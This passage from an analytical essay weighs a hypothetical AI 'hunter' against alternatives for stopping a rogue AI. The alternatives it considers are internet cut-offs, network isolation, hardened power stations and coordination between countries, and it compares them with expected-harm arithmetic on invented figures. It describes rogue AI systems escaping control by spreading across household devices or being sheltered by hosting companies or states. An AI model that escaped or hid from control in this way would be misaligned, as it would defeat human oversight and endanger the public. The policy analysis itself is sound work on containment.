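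An owner who refuses to remove a rogue AI often can't protect it, because the owner depends on other companies. If a householder ignores warnings, the Internet provider can disconnect the house. If a criminal hosting company refuses to remove the AI, the networks that carry its traffic can isolate it. A rogue AI scattered across household devices would also run slowly. Gruetzemacher expects excessive delays when a large model is split across many small machines.

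The hardest owner to deal with is a government that shelters the AI on its own networks with its own electricity, because the hunter then has the fewest substitutes and is most dangerous to use. Outsiders can cut the country's links to the rest of the world, but they can't remove the AI. A hunter might be able to, but using it would mean attacking a state's computers without consent, and if the state has nuclear weapons, the attack could start a war.

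In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, a hunter with a 20% chance of success prevented an expected 2.0 units of harm a year and caused 2.74. It would have needed a success rate of about 27% to prevent as much harm as it caused. If cut-off agreements and better security halved the yearly chance of a rogue AI that only a hunter could stop, the expected harm prevented would fall to 1.0 units a year, and the required success rate would rise to about 55%. Better patching would also reduce the harm from a stolen hunter, so the required rate would be somewhat lower than that.

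The supporter can fairly reply that the alternatives would mostly stop the weaker AI systems, and that the ones that got through would be the worst. If those caused twice the average loss, the benefit would return to 2.0 despite the smaller gap. Hardened power stations and manual switches matter here because they limit the damage from an AI that nobody has managed to stop, whereas a cut-off helps only to the extent that it works.

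The reply also holds only if governments and companies make these preparations in time. Vermeer considers it essential to coordinate before a crisis, because a country that acts alone at short notice takes large risks and will probably achieve too little. Companies that have not agreed in advance whose warning to trust could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about it.
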